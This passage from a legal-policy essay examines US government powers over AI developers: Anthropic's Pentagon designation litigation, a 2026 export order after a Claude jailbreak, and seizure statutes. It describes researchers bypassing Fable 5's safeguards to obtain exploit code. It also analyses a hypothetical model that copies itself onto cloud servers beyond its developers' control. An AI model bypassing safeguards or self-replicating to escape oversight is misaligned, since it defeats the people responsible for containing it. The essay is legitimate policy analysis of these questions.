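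The government's paperwork did not help its case. Michael finished his four-page memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He said that they weren't, but the record did not discuss any. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

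Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on Michael's claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin treated the earlier DPA threat as further evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, since the threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

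Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order agencies to stop using Claude, although, on other grounds, she blocked the agencies from carrying out the order. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of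 War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its challenge (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its finding. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On due process, the majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

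The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains why the courts disagreed, but they also saw the facts differently. Lin had examined one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority is right that a buyer can't be sure in advance what a model will refuse to do, but that is true of every company's models, and testing them seems a more obvious response than banning one supplier.

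Neither court decided whether Hegseth could have used the DPA, but the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would help the government in a similar case. Judges who defer this much to the Pentagon on whether Claude is a risk would probably also defer on whether it is "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. And if refusing contract terms is a business decision, a company would find it harder to argue that an order changing those terms compels its speech. But deference on facts would not settle whether Title I covers a product the company has never made.

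On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

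The full court had apparently not acted by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider campaign against Anthropic.

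### Scenario C: first use of a new model

In Scenario C, defense officials want priority access to a company's new model and the computing power behind it. Title I could probably get them that access. The company has offered to sell access on the usual terms, so it could hardly claim that the model is an item it doesn't supply. A company that kept such a model entirely for its own researchers could make that argument much more convincingly.

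Priority would not give the government exclusive use, and the company's usual terms might include limits like Anthropic's. If the Pentagon rejected those limits, the February dispute would start again over a more powerful model.

The statute's wording makes the computing power harder to obtain. A rated order takes priority over other contracts and orders, but a company that trains a model on its own computers is not performing a contract. The government could still order so much computing time that the company had to interrupt its training to supply it. If the company rents its computers, the government could obtain the computing power more easily by placing a rated order with the cloud provider, which would outrank the company's rental contract.

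The allocation power appears to go further. Chips are materials, cloud computing is a service and a data center is a facility, so the president could try to assign all three to defense work. To control how chips reach civilian buyers generally, the president would also have to make the act's extra findings on scarcity and hardship. Scarcity might be easy to show if the best chips were sold out. Even so, a court would probably want clearer authority from Congress, because the government would be redirecting a major industry's main resource with a power that presidents have barely used since the Korean War.

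Officials would also have to be careful about their reasons for ordering computing time. Some of the president's advisers want training stopped, and a large enough order would slow it. If the Defense Department really needed the computers, the slowdown would be a side effect of a lawful order. But if officials wrote to each other that they wanted to halt the training, the company's lawyers would quote them in court, as Anthropic's lawyers quoted Hegseth.

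## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. He relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive American technology away from foreign militaries. Lutnick, not the president, signed the letter, and nobody declared an emergency. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

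### Ten days from a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

On June 2, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new AI models voluntary. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a framework in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." Developers and officials would choose those partners together. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

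The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

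Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and everyone else in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

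Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the order. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not restricted. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, as Bracy reported in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

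On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

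The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the license requirement and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

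### What the jailbreak showed

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, jailbroke Fable 5, bypassing its safeguards to get it to identify software vulnerabilities.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort."

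Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement left this out, and it is closer to what Sacks described. Anthropic then tried the same task on at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all produced the same demonstration. If those tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model.

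The tests don't fully resolve the government's concern. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. An official who learned that someone had got past the safeguards might reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker could do. Anthropic replies that it set the safeguards to block many harmless requests too, and that the Amazon researchers got past them only for requests of this kind. By the end of June, nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable 5's dangerous abilities generally.

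Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best tools away from defenders. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts ordinary coding work more often. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when Lutnick wrote his letter, were extraordinarily strong.

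On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular jailbreak, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ended the export rules' reliance on IEEPA. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on a named company immediately and without public rulemaking. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

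Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It mentions informing a person that a license is required, so Congress expected letters of this kind. But the section covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include "a notice and comment period," according to the text published by FindLaw.

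Anthropic had released the models only three days before the letter, which left no time to complete that process for them. Commerce could try to rely on an earlier, broader identification of AI as an emerging technology. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick about the process in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked what technical evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access.

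Section 4817 also forbids controls on technology covered by IEEPA's exceptions, including the one for informational materials that helped TikTok. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exception as a limit that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 applies it to controls imposed under that section. If Fable 5 or its answers are informational materials, as one of Anthropic's customers argued in court, section 4817 cannot be the legal basis for the order.

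The letter's other legal basis is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic he saw such a risk, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

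The regulation doesn't fit the order well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines a military-intelligence use as developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on certain military equipment to support an armed service's intelligence organization. Lutnick's order also applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. The government could answer that Anthropic didn't know who its users were, so a Chinese officer might have opened an account under a Canadian name. But the officer could just as easily have used an American name, and the usual remedy for false names is an identity check.

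### Is using a model remotely an export?

Both grounds require an export or a similar transfer. Sending an item out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines deemed exports to cover only technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read), not object code (the version that computers run). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

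Model weights fit these rules fairly well, as Rozenshtein argues, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer types a question. A control on weights would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any customers. It might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Customers see only the model's answers. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model's technology. It notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the bureau's website after the letter.

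Commerce could argue that access to a model gradually gives away its technology through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But engineers can also reverse-engineer object code with enough effort, and the deemed-export rule still exempts object code.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument, that some answers could themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify, even if access to the model does not. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item. The argument would support a demand for better filters, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government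 would have to show that filters weren't good enough, which was the point in dispute.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, would give Commerce clearer authority. It would let the department control foreigners' remote access to restricted items whose use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. At the time of the vote, Commerce did not consider cloud computing services to be exports (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." The bill was still pending at the end of June.

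A bill passed by only one chamber is weak evidence of what an older law means, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers that already exist. Lawler, the bill's sponsor, was also mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips through the cloud. But he and the agency had both said that existing controls did not cover remote access, and Commerce changed its position five months later in a private letter. Under the rules in force in June, remote use of a model was probably not an export.

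### Limited review in court

A company that thinks an agency has misread its own rules would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most decisions under the export law from that act, including its rules on public comment and court review. The exemption doesn't remove the comment period in section 4817, because the export law itself requires it.

Anthropic could still have argued in court that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute. It would have had much more trouble winning by arguing that he had ignored an obvious alternative. That argument helped TikTok against the Commerce secretary in 2020, but TikTok could use it because the secretary had acted under IEEPA, which doesn't have the same exemption. A company may therefore find it easier to challenge a Commerce order issued under a declared emergency than one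 issued under ordinary export law.

The previous export law contained the same exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended its repeal. Congress kept it in the 2018 act.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so the judge never decided whether remote use is an export. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. With its newest products offline, a deal within 18 days was probably worth more to it than a court victory months later.

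### From one company to the rest of the industry

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model openly. The administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

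The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the administration had restricted Anthropic purely to punish it, since OpenAI had signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon in February. Some observers had suspected retaliation, particularly after Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order. But OpenAI also had good reason to agree, because it had just seen the administration restrict Anthropic after Anthropic reportedly refused a request.

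In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. It still hadn't published the framework on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic things that outsiders didn't know, such as which models it covers. The June order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long "early access" can last. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that a model could stay restricted to the government and a few chosen partners indefinitely, which might suit large AI companies that want to keep competitors out.

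On September 29, Trump and companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

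Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although none does so alone. The government influences what tests a model must pass, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries about secret favoritism. Without public rules, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's.

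The administration's formal denial is the disclaimer in the June order, but it covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and Lutnick used a different law.

"Licensing" is an accurate word in Anthropic's case, since Lutnick told the company to apply for a license. Other developers can apparently still release a model without permission, but they know that Commerce might order them to withdraw it. They also lack the protections that a licensing law could provide, such as published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Shortly before the letter, Amodei had proposed something closer to such a law, which would let the government block models that outside assessors found too dangerous.

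### Compared with a declared emergency

Lutnick's finding did much of the work that an emergency declaration might have done, with fewer formalities.

| | Emergency under the National Emergencies Act | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | The president | The Commerce secretary |
| What the official must find | A national emergency, plus a foreign threat if the president uses IEEPA | An unacceptable risk that exports will reach military intelligence in listed countries |
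| Evidence | The act sets no standard | The regulation sets no standard of proof; officials described one jailbreak to Anthropic |
| What becomes public | A proclamation in the Federal Register | Nothing automatically; Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
| What Congress receives | The proclamation at once, then spending reports | A report on controls under section 4817 at least every 180 days |
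| How it ends | The president ends it or lets it lapse after a year, or Congress passes a joint resolution | Commerce withdraws it; it has no end date, and Congress would need to pass an ordinary law |

Neither route requires the official to consult anyone who has tested the model, though Commerce at least has testers on its staff. The classified tests that Trump had ordered could not have been ready by June 12.

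Secrecy made the order harder to contest. If Bloomberg had not obtained the letter, Congress and Anthropic's customers would have known its contents mostly from the company's account. The letter was also much easier to withdraw than a typical emergency declaration. Lutnick reversed himself in 18 days without asking Trump to retract a proclamation, while presidents have been renewing the Iran emergency since 1979.

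### Scenarios A and B: the same letter in other hands

In Scenario A, where a foreign intelligence service has stolen a model's weights, the government would have a stronger legal case than it had in June, because weights are much easier to treat as controlled technology than answers to customers' questions. Commerce could write to the developer and cloud companies within hours to forbid further transfers without a license, and it would not have to reveal the secret intercept.

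The regulation Lutnick cited covers only the intelligence branches of armed services. If a civilian spy agency had stolen the weights, Commerce would have to cite a different rule. More importantly, the thieves have already taken the weights out of the country and would not apply for a license. A letter could discourage companies from making more copies, but running a copy already on a foreign server may not count as a new export or transfer. The president would still need IEEPA to freeze the thieves' assets.

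A letter like Lutnick's could make things worse in Scenario B, where a model has copied itself onto machines at two American cloud providers. Anthropic shut down its models because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign. But the company in Scenario B uses its model only internally and presumably knows its employees' nationalities, so it could comply by locking out its foreign engineers. That would leave the model running with fewer people to contain it.

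Government lawyers could instead argue that the model might copy itself to a server in another country, which would take its weights out of the United States without a license. A company that couldn't rule this out might shut down its own copies to avoid a penalty. This argument would be a more natural use of export law than the June order, though Commerce would still need a reason to think that military intelligence in a listed country might get the weights. It would not cover the copies already running at the two cloud providers. The president would need a power over computers inside the United States to have those switched off.

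## Stopping or seizing an AI project inside the United States

In Scenario B, where an American company's model has copied itself onto machines at two American cloud providers, IEEPA, the DPA and export controls give the president little or no power to switch anything off. To do so, the president would need to use another statute or claim the power directly from the Constitution. President Truman relied on the Constitution when he seized most of the steel industry in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

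### Truman and the steel mills

In December 1951 the steelworkers' union announced it would strike when its contracts expired at the end of the month. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union delayed the strike for 99 days. It accepted the board's proposals in March 1952, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. American troops were fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon they used contained steel. Truman's order (reprinted by FindLaw with the Court's opinions) cited the national emergency he had declared in December 1950 but no statute that allowed a seizure. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

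Truman had passed over three statutes:

- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. When Congress wrote that act, it had rejected an amendment that would have let presidents seize plants in such disputes.
- The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a military order, but the government had not placed any orders with the mills under that act.
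- The DPA then let him condemn property, which means taking it through a court process and paying for it. His lawyers called this "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Truman's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

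### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president has all of his own power plus whatever Congress can delegate, and a challenger will find it very hard to win.
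2. **Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.** The president is in a "zone of twilight," where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. **Congress has expressed or implied that it doesn't want it.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb." He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem.

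If no statute authorizes it, an order to halt a training run probably belongs in the second category, because Congress has neither created a procedure for stopping AI training nor refused to allow one. The Sanders bill to pause AI development has stalled, but that is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the 1947 vote was. The president would still need a constitutional power to support the order, and the company would argue that making rules for an industry is Congress's job.

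Taking custody of model weights is harder to defend. IEEPA allows confiscation only from foreign parties connected with hostilities or an attack, and Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse long ago. A judge could infer that Congress doesn't want presidents taking Americans' property on their own authority. Keeping a copy for safety would be milder than removing the company's only copies, but the government would still hold the company's most valuable asset. An order to take the weights probably belongs in the third category, though less clearly than Truman's did.

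Placing an AI laboratory under federal management would closely resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Federal law still allows the government to seize plants under certain conditions, and a president who ignored those conditions would repeat Truman's mistake.

The company's consent could change this. In June 1941 President Roosevelt seized a strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and Truman's lawyers cited that as precedent. Jackson replied that the owners had all but agreed, that they were under contract to supply the government, and that the plant held government property. If an AI company had defense contracts and its board asked for federal help, it would look more like the aircraft plant than the steel mills, but in Scenario B the executives don't want help.

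### Statutes that might supply the power

A president who found a suitable statute would move into Jackson's first category. These are the main candidates:

| Power | What must come first | In force? | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title II | A defense need | No, lapsed June 30, 1953 | Requisitioning or condemning property |
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company's refusal or failure to fill a military order | Yes | Running the plant to produce what the government needs |
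| Industrial mobilization law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or imminent war | Yes | Ordering products and seizing plants that don't comply |
| Communications Act, section 706(c) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency" | Yes | Closing or controlling radio stations |
| Communications Act, section 706(d) | A proclamation of a state or threat of war | Yes | Closing or controlling wire facilities |
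| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an official finding of an electricity emergency | Yes | Ordering temporary connections, generation and delivery of power |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president's written finding of a grid security emergency | Yes | Emergency orders to the grid's owners, operators and users |

Title II of the original Defense Production Act, which let presidents requisition property, would have been the most useful for stopping or seizing an AI project. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, explains that the act also let presidents set wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit, and that Congress let all of these powers lapse after the Korean War. People still credit the act with powers it has lost. The New Republic essay on AI and the Constitution, for example, claims that a president can use it to "conscript" any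 product with a military use, which describes Title II better than the priorities and allocations authority that survives in Title I.

### Seizing a plant to make it produce

The Selective Service provision, *Utilization of industry* in the U.S. Code, doesn't require a war or an emergency declaration. Under it, the president can order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission. If the company doesn't fill the order on time or give it the required priority, the president may take "immediate possession" of the plant and run it. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

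The government can seize a plant quickly. In September 1918, under an earlier law, it served an order on a Pennsylvania metalworking company and seized its plant the same day, as Justice Tom Clark noted in the steel case. Officials may place orders under the current law, but the president would have to decide personally to take a plant, because a 1991 executive order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, did not delegate that power.

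The section would be a poor fit for an AI company because it covers only articles and materials, and access to a model is usually a service. An order above $25 million also requires notice to Congress and a wait of 60 days in session. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, would have been well over that limit. The section lets either house block an order during the wait, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes almost certainly makes that power invalid. A court might well keep the notice and the wait.

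The larger problem is that the section is meant to let the government run a plant that isn't producing what the military needs, whereas in Scenario B the president wants a facility to stop. Officials could order something they knew the company couldn't deliver, then seize its data center when it failed. A judge who recognized the pretext would probably treat the seizure like Truman's.

The wartime version in the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* is no help unless war has begun or is imminent.

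### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act looks more promising because it lets a president close communications facilities. It has separate triggers for radio and wire, and whether it applies to an AI project depends mostly on the difference between them. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers as available during "wartime" or a "national emergency," which is accurate for the section as a whole but does not distinguish the two triggers.

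A president can close radio stations after proclaiming any national emergency. In Scenario B this would be easy but nearly useless, because data centers depend on fiber-optic cables. To close a facility for wire communication, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. Scenario B has no foreign enemy, so the proclamation would have to treat a runaway model as a threat of war, and few judges would accept that reading.

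Even if there were a threat of war, lawyers could argue about what counts as a wire facility. The cables and network equipment that connect a data center to the internet probably qualify. The computers that run the model are harder to include because they mostly process information instead of carrying it. But closing the connections might be enough, since a model that can't reach the network can't copy itself to new machines or attack other people's computers.

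The history of section 706 also weakens any claim that the president has an inherent power over cables. In June 1941, the Justice Department (1941) advised that in an "unlimited national emergency" the president could use the Army or Navy to control cable messages leaving the country. Section 706 did not then provide for closing wire facilities. Congress added that power in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, and allowed it only during a state or threat of war. A president who closed wire facilities today on the basis of an ordinary national emergency would be disregarding Congress's limit, which would put the action in Jackson's third category.

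### Cutting off the electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department respond to an electricity shortage or a sudden rise in demand without notice or a hearing. On January 24, 2026, during a severe winter storm, the department let the Texas grid operator order data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). Two days later, the department gave the same authority to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The orders could force data centers onto diesel power, according to Wittenberg's *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (2026).

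Under those orders, the data centers were supposed to keep computing on their own generators, so cutting grid power might not stop a model. The section's text in the U.S. Code authorizes orders for connections and for the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, but doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. The department could perhaps leave a data center without power by ordering electricity sent elsewhere during a real shortage, but that would be hard to justify if the grid had plenty of power and the danger was the model.

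The Trump administration has stretched this section before. In May 2025, a week before a 63-year-old coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered the plant's utility to keep it open. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen 2026) reports that this was the first such order the department had issued without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. State and federal regulators had already decided that the plant wasn't needed, and keeping it open cost more than $100 million within months. Klass and Owen contrast the order with a 1978 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Washington said that the section "speaks of 'temporary' emergencies." Challenges to the recent orders are still in the courts. If the government wins them, a future president will have more room to call something an electricity emergency, but would still need to argue that the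 power to order "delivery" of electricity includes the power to order disconnection.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to what a president would need. Under the U.S. Code, a grid security emergency includes a "malicious act using electronic communication" that disrupts, or is about to disrupt, systems essential to the grid's reliability. Once the president identifies one in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect the grid. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the written finding counts as the declaration, so the president doesn't need to invoke the National Emergencies Act. The orders can bind any "user" of critical electric infrastructure, which could include a large data center. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the president must make a new finding each time the secretary reissues it.

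If the model in Scenario B had broken into a power company's control systems, this section might let the secretary order the machines attacking the grid switched off. The AI company could argue that a "malicious act" requires a person with bad intentions. The government could fairly reply that Congress was trying to protect the grid, and that the damage would be the same whoever caused it. But the section wouldn't apply if the model had attacked only banks and software companies. It is odd that the best domestic power for stopping a dangerous model may be available only if the model attacks the grid.

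### Compensation and due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In the steel case, Justice William Douglas gave this as a reason to rule against Truman. He argued that a seizure creates a debt and only Congress can raise the money to pay it, so only Congress can authorize the seizure. The plant-seizure law and section 706 both provide for compensation, but a president who seized property without a statute would be committing money that Congress hadn't approved.

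How much the government owed would depend on what it did. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that it had to compensate a coal company whose mine it had seized during the Second World War to avert a strike. In 1958 the Court denied compensation to gold-mine owners whom the government had ordered to close during the same war, because officials had never taken possession of the mines. By that reasoning, the government would probably have to pay if it took over the management of an AI laboratory, but might not if it only halted training temporarily. It is less certain whether it would have to pay for destroying a model's weights. The Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots that the Army blew up in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, but it would be harder to prove that a model was dangerous than that an enemy army was advancing.

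Due process normally requires notice and a chance to object before the government takes someone's property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a hearing first, since the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong. A president could make the same argument about a model that was attacking other companies' computers. But nobody has a test for whether a model has escaped control that is as reliable as an inspection for spoiled poultry, which is a good reason to hold the hearing within days.

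### Are weights or research speech?

A free-speech challenge to a halt would depend on what the president had stopped. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon. A district court held that his source code was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people can read from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the model will say. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear. He would still build free-speech protections into any licensing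 system.

An order to halt the model in Scenario B would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, because the model is in internal use and stopping it would not prevent the company from publishing anything. An order forbidding the company's researchers to describe how they built the model would be much more vulnerable. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which means the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger. A president would therefore have good reason to leave research papers out of an order to shut down the model.

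Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. They mean a permanent system, but an emergency halt faces the same objection. If judges want clear authority for rules that companies have months to challenge, they should want some authority for an order that takes effect the night it is issued.

### Would judges defer in a real emergency?

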